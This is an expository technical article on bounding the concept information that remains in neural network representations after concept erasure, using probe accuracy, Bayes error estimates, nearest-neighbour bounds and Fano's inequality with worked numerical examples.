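# Bounding Residual Concept Information from Probe Accuracy with Fano-Type Inequalities

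## Concept labels, probes, Bayes error and mutual information

A neural network turns each input, such as a sentence, into vectors of numbers called representations, which its later layers use in place of the input. Representations often encode properties that the network's task does not require. For example, if a language model turns short biographies into vectors so that a program can sort them by profession, a small classifier can usually use the same vectors to predict the gender of the person described. A classifier trained to predict such a property from a representation is called a probe. Researchers use probes to find out whether a representation encodes a property, and they report the probe's accuracy on examples not used to train it.

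Probes are also used to test concept erasure, which alters representations so that a chosen property can no longer be read from them, while preserving the rest of their content. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) erased concepts in 119 settings across 13 language models and 40 image attributes. They scored erasure by what they call target leakage, the test-set performance of a probe trained to predict the erased concept from the altered vectors.

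Suppose such a probe is 80% accurate on a property that splits the data in half. Blind guessing would be 50% accurate, so some information about the property remains. It is harder to say how much, because the 80% describes only that one probe. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, describe the goal of erasure as protection against all adversaries, which a single accuracy cannot establish. The amount of information, measured in bits, does not depend on the choice of probe. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, define perfect erasure as the altered representation sharing zero bits with the concept. An error rate can only bound the number of bits, with Fano's inequality giving a lower bound and related results an upper bound.

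### Definitions, with a three-vector example

Write Z for the representation and C for the concept label, which takes one of M values. In practice Z is long: between 768 and 5,376 numbers in the settings of Avitan and colleagues. M can be 2, as for gender in most erasure datasets, or larger, as for the 16 part-of-speech tags of English that Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, tried to predict. The arithmetic is easier to follow with a representation so crude that it has only three possible values. Take a collection of biographies, half of them about women:

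| Vector | Share of biographies | Probability of "woman" | Probability of "man" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 40% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.469 |
| z₂ | 40% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.469 |
| z₃ | 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The prior is the set of class frequencies before Z is known, here 0.5 and 0.5. Its largest entry, the majority share p_max, is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. The posterior is the set of class probabilities once Z is known, so each row of the table is one posterior.

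Entropy measures the uncertainty in a distribution. *Information Theory* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2023) defines it as the average of log 1/P(c) over the classes, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Two equally likely classes have an entropy of 1 bit, while a 90/10 split has 0.469 bits. The entropy of a two-way split with probabilities e and 1 − e is called the binary entropy, written h(e). Sixteen equally likely classes would have an entropy of 4 bits. The English tags in Pimentel and colleagues' data have 3.61 bits, because some tags are more common than others.

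Conditional entropy, H(C|Z), is the entropy of the posterior averaged over all the vectors. In the example it is 0.8 × 0.469 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.575 bits. The mutual information I(C;Z) is H(C) − H(C|Z), or 1 − 0.575 = 0.425 bits. After an attempt at erasure, this is the residual information. Mutual information measures the average reduction in uncertainty, but a single observation can increase uncertainty. Polyanskiy and Wu illustrate this with two fair coins and a label that is 1 if either coin shows 1. The label has 0.811 bits of entropy. Learning that the first coin shows 0 raises the entropy to 1 bit, and learning that it shows 1 lowers it to 0, so the average is 0.5 bits.

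A probe assigns a predicted class Ĉ to every vector. Suppose a probe assigns "woman" to z₁ and "man" to both z₂ and z₃. Its probe error e, the true probability that it is wrong, is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18. This probe picks a most probable class for each vector, so 0.18 is also the Bayes error e*, the lowest error that any classifier could reach from Z. A probe that assigned "woman" to every vector would have e = 0.5, while e* would still be 0.18. The errors of real probes lie somewhere between these two cases, at an unknown distance above e*.

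By the data-processing inequality, no function of Z can carry more information about C than Z does. The probe's prediction Ĉ is such a function. It maps both z₂ and z₃ to "man", which is correct 76.7% of the time. Merging the two values doesn't reduce accuracy, but it lowers the mutual information with C from 0.425 bits for Z to 0.342 bits for Ĉ.

Erasure that computes new vectors from the old ones alone is also a function of Z, so it cannot increase the information about the concept. Mapping all three vectors to a single point would reduce that information to zero and raise the Bayes error to 0.5, but it would also destroy everything else in the representation. Simai and colleagues rule this out with a second condition in their definition. The erased representation must keep the most information about the original among all deterministic representations that share zero bits with the concept.

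### Two averages of the same posterior

The Bayes error and the conditional entropy are both averages over the posterior:

e* = 1 − E[max_c P(c|Z)]

H(C|Z) = E[H(P(·|Z))]

Here E is the average over inputs. The first line uses only the probability of the most likely class in each posterior, because the best guess is always that class and is wrong whenever the true class is different. The second line uses the whole posterior. With many classes, the highest probability doesn't determine how the rest is distributed. If one class has probability 0.8, the other 0.2 may all belong to one other class, giving an entropy of 0.722 bits, or be spread evenly over fifteen, giving 1.503 bits.

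With two classes, a largest posterior probability of 0.8 fixes the other at 0.2. Error and information still do not determine each other, because the posterior can be more certain for some inputs than for others. Two representations of a balanced binary concept can show this.

In representation A, the posterior for every input is 0.8 for one class and 0.2 for the other, so the best guess is wrong 20% of the time. The conditional entropy is h(0.2) = 0.722 bits, so I(C;Z) = 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits.

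In representation B the posterior is an even split for 40% of inputs and certain for the remaining 60%. The best guess is wrong half the time on the first group and never on the second, so the Bayes error is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, as before. The conditional entropy is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4 bits, and I(C;Z) = 0.6 bits.

B therefore contains more than twice as much information about the concept as A, even though the best accuracy is 80% for both. This matters if the concept is gender and the worry is that it will be exposed, because an adversary can be certain of the gender of three in five people from B, but of nobody's from A.

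Both representations correspond to noisy channels familiar from coding theory. A is the binary symmetric channel, which flips the bit with a fixed probability, here 0.2. B is the binary erasure channel, which delivers either the bit intact or a blank, here with probability 0.4 of a blank. (This sense of "erasure" is unrelated to concept erasure.) Jiao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *On the degradations of Binary-Input Discrete Memoryless Channels*, write the general symmetric case as a mixture. With probability p_i, the input passes through a symmetric channel with flip probability ε_i, between 0 and 1/2. The error is then Σ p_i ε_i and the information is 1 − Σ p_i h(ε_i). Because h is curved, two mixtures with the same error can carry different amounts of information. The three-vector example is such a mixture, with ε = 0.1 for 80% of inputs and ε = 0.5 for the rest.

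A and B are the two extremes among symmetric binary channels with the same error probability. *Low density majority codes and the problem of graceful degradation* (2019) contains a lemma showing that the binary symmetric channel (A) is the most degraded of these and the erasure channel (B) the least, where "degraded" means that adding noise to the better channel's output can produce the worse channel's output. Replacing each blank in B with an unmarked coin toss gives A, which is right 60% + 20% = 80% of the time. The error stays at 0.2, but 0.322 bits are lost because the output no longer shows which guesses are reliable. Mixtures of A and B give every value of mutual information between 0.278 and 0.6 bits.

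An error rate also means little without the prior. In an extreme example adapted from *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), X takes one of ten equally likely nonzero values, so its entropy is 3.32 bits, and a probe predicts two targets from X. The first target is always 0. The second equals X half the time and 0 otherwise. The probe makes no errors on the first target, although X carries 0 bits about it. On the second, the probe is right at most half the time, although X carries 1.66 bits about it. Ranking the targets by accuracy therefore reverses their ranking by mutual information with X.

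### Probing as estimation of mutual information

Early probing researchers reported accuracies and disagreed about how powerful a probe should be. Many preferred simple probes because they feared that a complex one would learn the task itself and so reveal nothing about the representation. Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that probing is best understood as estimating I(C;Z). Their argument uses the cross-entropy of a probe that outputs class probabilities. Cross-entropy is the average of log 1/q, where q is the probability the probe gave to the correct class. It equals H(C|Z) plus a nonnegative term that measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true posteriors, so H(C) minus the cross-entropy is at most I(C;Z). A better probe shrinks that term and brings the estimate closer to I(C;Z), so on their view one should always use the best probe available, however complex.

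They applied this to BERT, a widely used language model, in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the one that did best on validation data. For English parts of speech, the cross-entropy was 0.23 bits and the entropy of the tags was 3.61 bits, so BERT's vectors carry at least about 3.38 bits of information about the tags. The Basque result shows a weakness of the method. BERT's vectors reflect the whole sentence, and in theory they cannot contain less information about the tags than vectors that depend on the word alone, but the estimate for BERT was 0.06 bits lower. They attribute this to the difficulty of fitting probes on a finite training set, which made the extra term larger for BERT.

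The same paper used the data-processing inequality to argue that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence they encode. The argument rests on the mild assumption that BERT gives every sentence distinct vectors, so the sentence could in principle be recovered from them. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of the language and nothing about BERT. BERT may still make the information easier to extract. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged this but left it to others to define ease of extraction.

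*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of information that depends on which predictors are allowed. Its motivating example is an intercepted ciphertext, which has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would break the code, but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. The paper fixes a family V of allowed predictors and replaces each entropy in mutual information with the lowest cross-entropy that a member of V can reach. The resulting V-information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible predictor. With a smaller V, processing can increase V-information, as decryption does. This does not violate the data-processing inequality because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, processing creates no new information and can only make existing information more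 usable.

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, called the 2020 conclusion "rather unintuitive" and proposed a measure that depends on how many labelled examples the probe has had. They found that with very few examples, BERT's long vectors make less information available than ignoring the input. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) renews the objection, criticizing Shannon's theory for assuming observers with unlimited computing power, and proposes another measure for observers with limited computing power.

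For erasure, the objection matters only when I(C;Z) is positive, because the information may then be beyond what any realistic adversary can extract. When I(C;Z) is zero, no probe of any size can beat the majority share. The argument about distinct vectors also applies here. Deleting one direction from a vector of 768 numbers will rarely make the vectors of two different texts coincide. As long as they stay distinct, the mutual information and the Bayes error do not change, even if the probe's accuracy falls a long way. For existing nonlinear methods, Simai and colleagues describe the resulting doubt as whether the attribute is "removed or merely harder to recover", and a fall in accuracy is consistent with both.

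## What a probe's test accuracy says about the Bayes error

Suppose half of a set of held-out biographies are about women, and a probe for gender classifies 56% of the set correctly. Its error e is then about 0.44. No probe can have an error below the Bayes error e*, so e* ≤ e. The Bayes error could still be anywhere from 0 to about 0.44, because another classifier might be right every time from the same vectors.

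This asymmetry also applies when converting error into bits. A probe's error, however high, gives only an upper bound on e*. An upper bound is enough to show that some information remains, but showing that little remains requires a lower bound.

### Why a probe's error exceeds the Bayes error

Sometimes the probe's family contains no good classifier for the concept. Suppose vectors have two coordinates, each 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and the concept is whether the coordinates are equal. The vector determines the concept, so e* = 0. A linear probe separates the classes with a straight line, and the best line cuts off one corner and classifies three of the four combinations correctly, for an accuracy of 75%. Training may not find such a line. Logistic regression, a common linear probe, minimises cross-entropy, and on these vectors the minimum gives every input a probability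 of one half, so its accuracy is 50%.

Limited training data widens the gap, because the classifier that does best on a small sample may not be the best in the family. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) separates this estimation error from the approximation error, which is the difference between the lowest error in the family and e*. With independent samples, bounds on the estimation error hold for every distribution of the data, but no such bound exists for the approximation error, which can shrink arbitrarily slowly as the family grows. Enlarging the family also tends to raise the estimation error, so a larger probe may do worse than a smaller one with the same data.

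Poor optimisation is the remaining cause. Snapp, Psaltis and Venkatesh, in *Asymptotic slowing down of the nearest-neighbor classifier*, noted that a sample proportional to a neural network's capacity is enough, in principle, to identify weights close to the best for that architecture. The theory does not show that any algorithm can find those weights in a reasonable time, or that the architecture suits the problem. The architecture's best performance may be "substantially poorer than that of a Bayes classifier".

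### Sampling error in the test accuracy

The ceiling e* ≤ e refers to the probe's true error, and a test set gives only an estimate of it. In their 1996 textbook, Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, bound the difference with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its mean. If ê is the error observed on m test examples, then

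P(|ê − e| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2m)), which is 0.0136 for m = 10,000. If the observed accuracy is 56%, the 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy is therefore 54.6% to 57.4%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval is narrower than Hoeffding's because it uses the exact binomial distribution of the number of errors. It contains every error rate e at which the probability of getting at least as many errors as observed and the probability of getting at most as many are both above 2.5%. For 4,400 errors in 10,000, it gives an accuracy between 55.0% and 57.0%. The difference is larger when errors are rare, because Hoeffding's inequality does not use the variance. For 100 errors in 10,000, Hoeffding's upper bound on the true error rate is 2.4%, while the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.8% to 1.2%.

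An upper bound on e* uses only the upper end of the interval for e, so the whole 5% error probability can go on that side. For the probe with 56% accuracy, this gives e* ≤ 0.452 from Hoeffding and e* ≤ 0.448 from Clopper–Pearson. Both bounds are well below 0.5, so some information about gender remains. Both also assume independent test examples. Ten thousand words from a few hundred sentences are not independent, so the correct interval for a part-of-speech probe is wider than the formula gives.

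Another correction is necessary if 56% is the best of several scores on the same test set. Fifty probes that guess at random on 1,000 balanced examples will produce a top score of about 53.6% on average, if they guess independently of one another. Luck of this kind makes the ceiling on e* too low and so creates the appearance of information where there may be none. Devroye and colleagues handle it by adding up the failure probabilities of all K classifiers:

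P(some classifier has |ê − e| > ε) ≤ 2K exp(−2mε²).

For K = 50 and m = 10,000, the margin rises from 1.36 to 1.95 percentage points, so the true accuracy of the winning probe is between 54.1% and 57.9%. For K = 1,000 the margin is only 2.3 points, because it grows with the square root of log K. The probes need not be independent, but the researcher must fix the set before looking at the test labels and count every probe in it, including unreported ones. Choosing the winner on separate validation data and testing it once avoids the correction.

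The same inequality implies that the winner's true accuracy is within two margins, here 3.9 points, of the best true accuracy among the fifty classifiers. It doesn't limit how much better a classifier outside the fifty could do.

### A floor from nearest neighbours

The error of one simple classifier, the nearest-neighbour rule, does give a lower bound on e*, at least in theory. The rule gives each new vector the label of the closest training vector. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed in 1967 that, with unlimited training data, its error is at most twice the Bayes error, so e* is at least half the rule's error.

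The derivation starts from a single vector z. As the training set grows, the nearest neighbour of z gets so close that the two have nearly the same posterior. Their labels then behave like independent draws from one posterior with class probabilities p_c, and differ with probability 1 − Σ p_c².

Let r be the lowest possible error at z, so that the most likely class has probability 1 − r. The other M − 1 classes share the remaining r. Their squares add up to the least when they share it equally, which gives

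Σ p_c² ≥ (1 − r)² + r²/(M − 1).

The two labels therefore differ with probability at most 2r − M r²/(M − 1). Averaging over all inputs turns r into e*, and the average of r² is at least the square of the average. Writing e_NN for the large-sample error of the rule,

e_NN ≤ e*(2 − M e*/(M − 1)).

Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, state this result together with the simpler bound e* ≤ e_NN. They note that the two bounds coincide if all classes are equally likely and C is independent of Z. A balanced concept meets both conditions after perfect erasure, so the bounds determine e* exactly in the case that matters for an erasure claim.

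Solving the inequality for e* gives the floor:

e* ≥ ((M − 1)/M) × (1 − √(1 − M e_NN/(M − 1))).

For a balanced binary concept with e_NN = 0.48, the square root is √0.04 = 0.2, so e* ≥ ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.4. No classifier could then be right more than 60% of the time. With sixteen classes and e_NN = 0.9, the same formula gives e* ≥ 0.75.

| Large-sample nearest-neighbour error, two classes | Floor under e* | Highest possible accuracy |
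|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 50.0% |
| 0.49 | 0.429 | 57.1% |
| 0.48 | 0.400 | 60.0% |
| 0.45 | 0.342 | 65.8% |
| 0.40 | 0.276 | 72.4% |

The floor on the Bayes error drops steeply as the nearest-neighbour error falls just below 0.5. When a nearest-neighbour rule beats chance by one point, another classifier may beat chance by seven. A small sampling error in the test accuracy can therefore change the floor considerably. If the observed error is 0.48 on 10,000 test examples, the true error may be as low as 0.466, which would lower the floor from 0.40 to 0.37.

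In the three-vector example of the previous section, two labels from the same vector differ with probability 0.18 for z₁ and z₂ and 0.5 for z₃, so e_NN = 0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.244. The Bayes error e* therefore lies between 0.142 and 0.244, and its true value is 0.18. With only three possible vectors, a modest training set contains an exact copy of each. Real representations almost never repeat, and the nearest neighbour may be far away.

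Cover and Hart needed some conditions on the distribution of the data. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, gave two proofs of a more general result, and the textbook states the limit for every distribution. Smoothness affects only the speed of convergence. Snapp and colleagues worked out that speed for smooth densities bounded away from zero. With N training vectors in d dimensions, the error of the rule is approximately

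e_NN + a/N^(2/d),

where a depends on the distributions and on d. They checked the formula by simulation on two overlapping normal distributions, in one to five dimensions with up to 200 training vectors, and the power law fitted well.

Ten times as much data cuts the excess error by a factor of 100 in one dimension, but by only 0.6% in 768 dimensions, the lowest activation dimension in Avitan and colleagues' experiments. Bringing the excess below δ takes more than (a/δ)^(d/2) training vectors, which would be 10^768 for a = 1, δ = 0.01 and d = 768. Activations may occupy a region with far fewer effective dimensions, which would make convergence faster, but a researcher would have to establish this separately.

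The excess error also raises the floor on e*, which can make the floor false. Suppose the nearest-neighbour rule has an error of 0.48 on the available data but would reach 0.40 with unlimited data. Putting 0.48 into the formula gives a floor of 0.40, while the correct floor is 0.276. The researcher would conclude that no classifier can exceed 60% accuracy, when one with 72% may exist. That mistake can make the erasure method look more effective than it is. A probe with too little data still gives a valid ceiling on e*, though a loose one.

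### No estimator works for every distribution

Other methods have the same problem as nearest neighbours. Devroye and colleagues proved that for any sample size, any method of estimating e* and any ε > 0, there is a binary problem on which the estimate is off by at least 1/4 − ε on average. Since e* is between 0 and 1/2 in a binary problem, always answering 1/4 would do about as well as any method in the worst case.

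Their proof compares two situations in which Z takes one of a huge number of equally likely values. In the first, every label is a fresh coin toss, so e* = 1/2. In the second, a coin toss has fixed each value's label in advance, so the value determines the label and e* = 0. If no value repeats in the sample, the data in both situations are distinct values with random labels, so the estimator has to return the same number x. Its errors are |x − 1/2| and |x|, which average at least 1/4. With ten billion possible values, a sample of 10,000 has no repeats 99.5% of the time.

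Probing datasets share the crucial feature of this construction, since two different texts hardly ever produce the same vector. Estimating e* from such data therefore requires an assumption about how the posteriors at different vectors are related. The limit e_NN is no easier to estimate. It is 1/2 in the coin-toss situation and 0 in the other, and the same lower bound of 1/4 − ε applies to the worst-case error of every estimate of it, a proof the textbook leaves as an exercise.

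These results allow the bad distribution to change with the sample size. For a fixed distribution, some estimates always converge to e*, such as the error of a classifier whose error tends to e* for every distribution. But Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999), in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation*, proved that no rate of convergence can be guaranteed. For any sequence of estimators and any sequence of positive numbers shrinking to zero, however slowly, there is a single distribution for which the expected error of the estimate is at least as large as the corresponding number at infinitely many sample sizes. A researcher who sees an estimate settle down as the data grow therefore cannot conclude that it has reached e*.

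*The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error* (Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues, 2003) extends the result to regression, showing that no estimate of the smallest possible mean squared error in predicting Y from X converges quickly for all distributions. For a label coded as 0 or 1, this minimum error equals half of e_NN, so the Cover–Hart problem is a special case of the regression problem. The paper also discusses two estimators for when the regression function is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between two inputs.

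Assuming smoothness of this sort is the usual way around the problem, but the amount of data needed then depends on the dimension. *Learning to Benchmark* (2019) describes an estimator of e* with a mean squared error of order N^(−2γ/(γ+d)), where γ measures how smooth the class densities are. With γ = 1 and d = 768, ten times the data improves this rate by 0.6%. The assumption must also include a numerical bound on how fast the posterior can vary. Devroye and colleagues note that their negative results on how fast a classifier approaches e* still hold when Z is uniform on [0, 1] and the posterior is infinitely differentiable, because such a posterior can still oscillate arbitrarily fast. A sample cannot reveal whether the posterior satisfies the bound.

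Estimators remain useful where their assumptions are plausible. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) compares methods based on nearest neighbours, divergences and kernel density estimates, and gives minimum sample sizes for different numbers of features. In *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee*, Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) objected that researchers had usually compared such methods only on synthetic data with known distributions. Their framework adds known amounts of label noise to real data. Flipping each binary label with probability ρ changes the Bayes error e* to (1 − 2ρ)e* + ρ, so researchers can check whether an estimate changes correctly as noise is added, even if they don't know the original e*.

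### Soft labels

The impossibility proof depends on seeing only one label for each value of Z. A few more independent labels for the same value would show whether the label is predetermined or decided by a coin toss, because coin tosses would soon disagree. Soft labels can supply this missing information. Each is a class probability attached to an individual example, ideally its true posterior. For two classes, *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) proposes estimating e* directly from soft labels by averaging the smaller of η_i and 1 − η_i, where η_i is the probability that example i belongs to the positive class. The paper also gives a version that needs only the probabilities for positive examples and the share of positives in the population.

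The calculation does not use the vectors, so their dimension does not matter. Given exact posteriors for 10,000 examples, the estimate is within 0.007 of e* with 95% confidence. But exact posteriors are rarely available, so researchers use substitutes.

One substitute for the true posterior is the average of several people's yes/no answers. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, proved that the resulting estimate of e* is on average no higher than e*, provided each answer is an independent draw from the true posterior. With one answer per example, the estimate is always 0. With three answers and a true posterior of one half, the share of the less common answer is 0 a quarter of the time and 1/3 otherwise, so the estimate averages 0.25 when e* is 0.5. This underestimation is harmless if the goal is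 a lower bound on e*.

With m answers per example, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/m if the posteriors are far from one half, but only in proportion to 1/√m if they are close to it. Ushio and colleagues applied their bound to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with its ten classes merged into animals and non-animals. With about 50 answers per image, the bias is at most 0.00276, whereas the earlier bound was 0.557. The bias would be much larger for a well-erased concept, because its posteriors would all be near one half. Fifty answers per example would then give an average estimate of 0.444 instead of 0.5.

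A worse problem arises when the answers come from the wrong distribution. The soft labels for CIFAR-10 come from people who saw the images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, which made them less certain, whereas the original labels were based on the full-size pictures. Ushio and colleagues report that the earlier method, applied to these soft labels, gives a Bayes error estimate above the 0.05% test error of a Vision Transformer, an image-recognition network. Since e* cannot exceed the error of any classifier, the soft labels must have overstated the uncertainty.

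Ushio and colleagues show that calibrated soft labels do not guarantee an accurate estimate of the Bayes error e*. Soft labels are calibrated if 80% of the examples labelled 0.8 are positive, and likewise for every other value. Suppose two equally common classes do not overlap, so e* = 0, and every example is labelled 0.5. The labels are perfectly calibrated, but the estimate is 0.5. More generally, when calibrated scores are a function of Z, the average of the smaller probability is the lowest error reachable from the scores alone, which is at least e*. A probe's own calibrated probabilities therefore give another upper bound on e*, but no lower bound.

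Their solution is isotonic calibration. It needs one true label per example and soft labels that rank the examples correctly by posterior, even if their values are distorted. The method replaces the soft labels with the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities that best fits the true labels, and the resulting estimate converges to e* at a rate of about n^(−1/3) for n examples. In tests on six real datasets with Renggli and colleagues' framework, it ranked among the top three of ten calibration methods on five. The theory covers only two classes. The ranking condition is also strong, and a probe's scores are not guaranteed to meet it. If the probe has missed a nonlinear pattern in Z, it will rank vectors wrongly, and no monotone correction can fix the order.

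Soft labels do exist for some inputs. ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs used by Ushio and colleagues, has 100 human judgements for each pair. These judgements estimate the posterior given the text, but an erasure experiment needs the posterior given the altered vector. The network and the erasure compute that vector from the text, so its Bayes error can't be lower than the text's, and good soft labels for the text therefore give a lower bound on e*. However, this bound is the same before and after erasure, and it is close to zero for most concepts of interest, because the text makes the concept clear to a reader, as "she" and "her" make gender clear in a biography.

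Obtaining soft labels for the vector itself would require many people whose biographies map to the same vector, or annotators who could infer gender from its 768 numbers. Synthetic data avoids this problem because an experimenter who chooses the class distributions can compute the posterior of every vector exactly.

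## A lower bound on residual information from Fano's inequality

Fano's inequality turns the error of any probe into a minimum number of bits, so it needs no estimate of the Bayes error. For a probe with error e on a concept with M classes,

H(C|Z) ≤ h(e) + e log(M − 1).

Subtracting both sides from H(C) gives a lower bound on the residual information:

I(C;Z) ≥ H(C) − h(e) − e log(M − 1).

The right-hand side depends only on the class frequencies, the number of classes and the probe's error. For example, the English part-of-speech tags that Pimentel and colleagues used have 16 classes and an entropy of 3.61 bits. If a probe tagged 95% of words correctly, h(0.05) would be 0.286 bits and 0.05 × log 15 would be 0.195 bits. The representation would then carry at least 3.61 − 0.286 − 0.195 = 3.13 bits about the tags.

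The bound holds whichever probe reached the 95%. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, state the inequality for a guess produced by any means, and the version in Polyanskiy and Wu explicitly allows randomized guesses. A probe that is too simple, badly trained or short of data has a higher error, which weakens the bound but leaves it valid. A researcher can therefore put a measured accuracy straight into the formula, after allowing for sampling error in the test set.

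Robert Fano derived the inequality in the early 1950s while teaching a PhD seminar at MIT, and included it in his 1961 textbook, *Transmission of Information*.

### Proof

Scarlett and Cevher explain the inequality with two questions. Someone who has seen the probe's guess can find the true class by first asking whether the guess is right. The answer gives at most h(e) bits. If the guess is wrong, which happens a fraction e of the time, they then ask which of the other M − 1 classes is the true one, and the answer gives at most log(M − 1) more bits.

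The proof makes this exact. Let E be 1 if the probe is wrong and 0 if it is right. The chain rule for entropy breaks the uncertainty about a pair of variables into the uncertainty about one of them plus the uncertainty about the other once the first is known. Applying it to C and E in both orders, with Z known throughout, gives

H(C,E|Z) = H(C|Z) + H(E|C,Z)

H(C,E|Z) = H(E|Z) + H(C|E,Z).

Anyone who knows the vector can compute the probe's prediction, and anyone who also knows the label can see whether the prediction is right. H(E|C,Z) is therefore zero, and equating the two lines gives

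H(C|Z) = H(E|Z) + H(C|E,Z).

When E = 0, the label equals the prediction, so no uncertainty about it remains. Only the cases with E = 1 contribute to the last term, and they have probability e:

H(C|Z) = H(E|Z) + e H(C|Z, E=1).

The steps so far are all equalities, and two inequalities complete the proof. Knowing Z cannot increase the average uncertainty about E, so H(E|Z) ≤ H(E) = h(e). After an error, only M − 1 classes are possible, so H(C|Z, E=1) ≤ log(M − 1). Substituting both gives Fano's inequality. The proof in *Quantum information theory* uses the same error variable and the same two applications of the chain rule.

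If a probe makes random choices, C and Z no longer determine whether it is right, so the argument needs one more step. Adding the probe's random numbers to Z makes the probe a fixed function of the enlarged vector. This leaves H(C|Z) unchanged because the random numbers are independent of the label and the original vector.

### What the bound leaves out

Because the proof uses an inequality in only two places, the amount it gives away has exactly two parts:

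I(C;Z) = [H(C) − h(e) − e log(M − 1)] + [h(e) − H(E|Z)] + e[log(M − 1) − H(C|Z, E=1)].

The first bracket is Fano's bound. The term h(e) − H(E|Z) measures how much the probe's error rate varies across vectors, and the last term measures how unevenly the errors fall on the wrong classes. Neither term can be negative. Liang (2011), in *A note on Fanos inequality*, had already found an identity relating conditional entropy to the probability of error and used it to derive a necessary and sufficient condition for the bound to be tight.

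Representations A and B, the two balanced binary examples with a Bayes error of 20%, show the effect of a varying error rate. Fano's bound is 1 − h(0.2) = 0.278 bits for both, and the term for uneven confusion is zero because there is only one wrong class. In A, the probe is wrong 20% of the time at every vector, so H(E|Z) = h(0.2). The variation term is therefore also zero, and the bound equals the true information. In B, the error rate is 50% for two-fifths of the inputs and zero for the rest, so H(E|Z) is only 0.4 bits. The variation term is 0.722 − 0.4 = 0.322 bits, and adding it to the bound gives B's true information, 0.6 bits. B loses these 0.322 bits when coin tosses replace its blanks.

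A probe can confuse classes unevenly only if there are at least three. Suppose a concept consists of four equally common professions: nurse, doctor, lawyer and judge. Given any vector, one profession has probability 0.7 and the other in the same field has probability 0.3. A probe that picks the more likely one has an error of 0.3, and Fano's bound is 2 − 0.881 − 0.3 × log 3 = 0.643 bits. The true information is 2 − 0.881 = 1.119 bits. The error rate is constant, so all of the missing 0.475 bits come from the bound's assumption that when the probe wrongly predicts nurse, the true profession is equally likely to be doctor, lawyer or judge. The representation always separates medicine from law, which alone provides one bit.

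The identity also holds for bad probes. In the three-vector example from the beginning, a probe that assigns "woman" to every biography has an error of 0.5, so Fano's bound is zero. The probe's error rate is 0.1 at z₁, 0.9 at z₂ and 0.5 at z₃, which gives H(E|Z) = 0.575 bits. The variation term is therefore 1 − 0.575 = 0.425 bits, which is all the information the representation has. The best probe has an error of 0.18, for which the bound is 0.320 bits. Using the best probe leaves the total unchanged but moves 0.320 bits from the variation term, where a researcher who sees only the accuracy cannot detect them, into the bound.

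Fano's bound is exact when both slack terms are zero. This requires the probe to have the same error probability at every vector and the M − 1 wrong classes to be equally likely at each one. In Sason and Verdú's equivalent condition on the posteriors, the most likely class has probability 1 − e at every vector and each of the others has probability e/(M − 1). For a balanced concept, a representation with these posteriors exists for every error up to 1 − 1/M. It corresponds to the M-ary symmetric channel, the version of A with M classes. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) note in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* that this channel has the least mutual information of any with the same error rate. So no one can improve the bound for a balanced concept without further data. When the class frequencies are unequal, the required posteriors may be impossible. Ho and Verdú derive a tight bound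 for that case in *On the interplay between conditional entropy and error probability*.

A researcher who knows only Z's values and one label for each usually cannot compute the slack terms, because they depend on the posteriors. Karim and colleagues avoid this by applying the same decomposition to the output Ĉ instead of Z. Both slack terms then depend only on how often each prediction occurs with each true class, but the total is the information in the output, I(C;Ĉ), rather than I(C;Z). For the best probe in the three-vector example, the prediction "woman" is wrong 10% of the time and "man" 23.3%. This difference adds 0.022 bits, raising the total from 0.320 to the 0.342 bits found earlier for Ĉ.

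### Balanced binary concepts

With two equally common classes, H(C) = 1 and log(M − 1) = 0, so the bound becomes

I(C;Z) ≥ 1 − h(e).

| Probe accuracy | Gain over chance (percentage points) | Minimum information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1 | 0.0003 |
| 56% | 6 | 0.010 |
| 60% | 10 | 0.029 |
| 70% | 20 | 0.119 |
| 80% | 30 | 0.278 |
| 90% | 40 | 0.531 |
| 95% | 45 | 0.714 |
| 99% | 49 | 0.919 |

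Some textbooks and papers use a simpler form of the inequality for balanced concepts, I ≥ (1 − e) log M − 1, which replaces h(e) by its maximum of 1 bit and M − 1 by M. Scarlett and Cevher say this makes little difference when M is moderate or large, but warn against using it for two classes. With M = 2, the right-hand side is (1 − e) − 1 = −e, so the lower bound is never positive, even for a probe that is always right.

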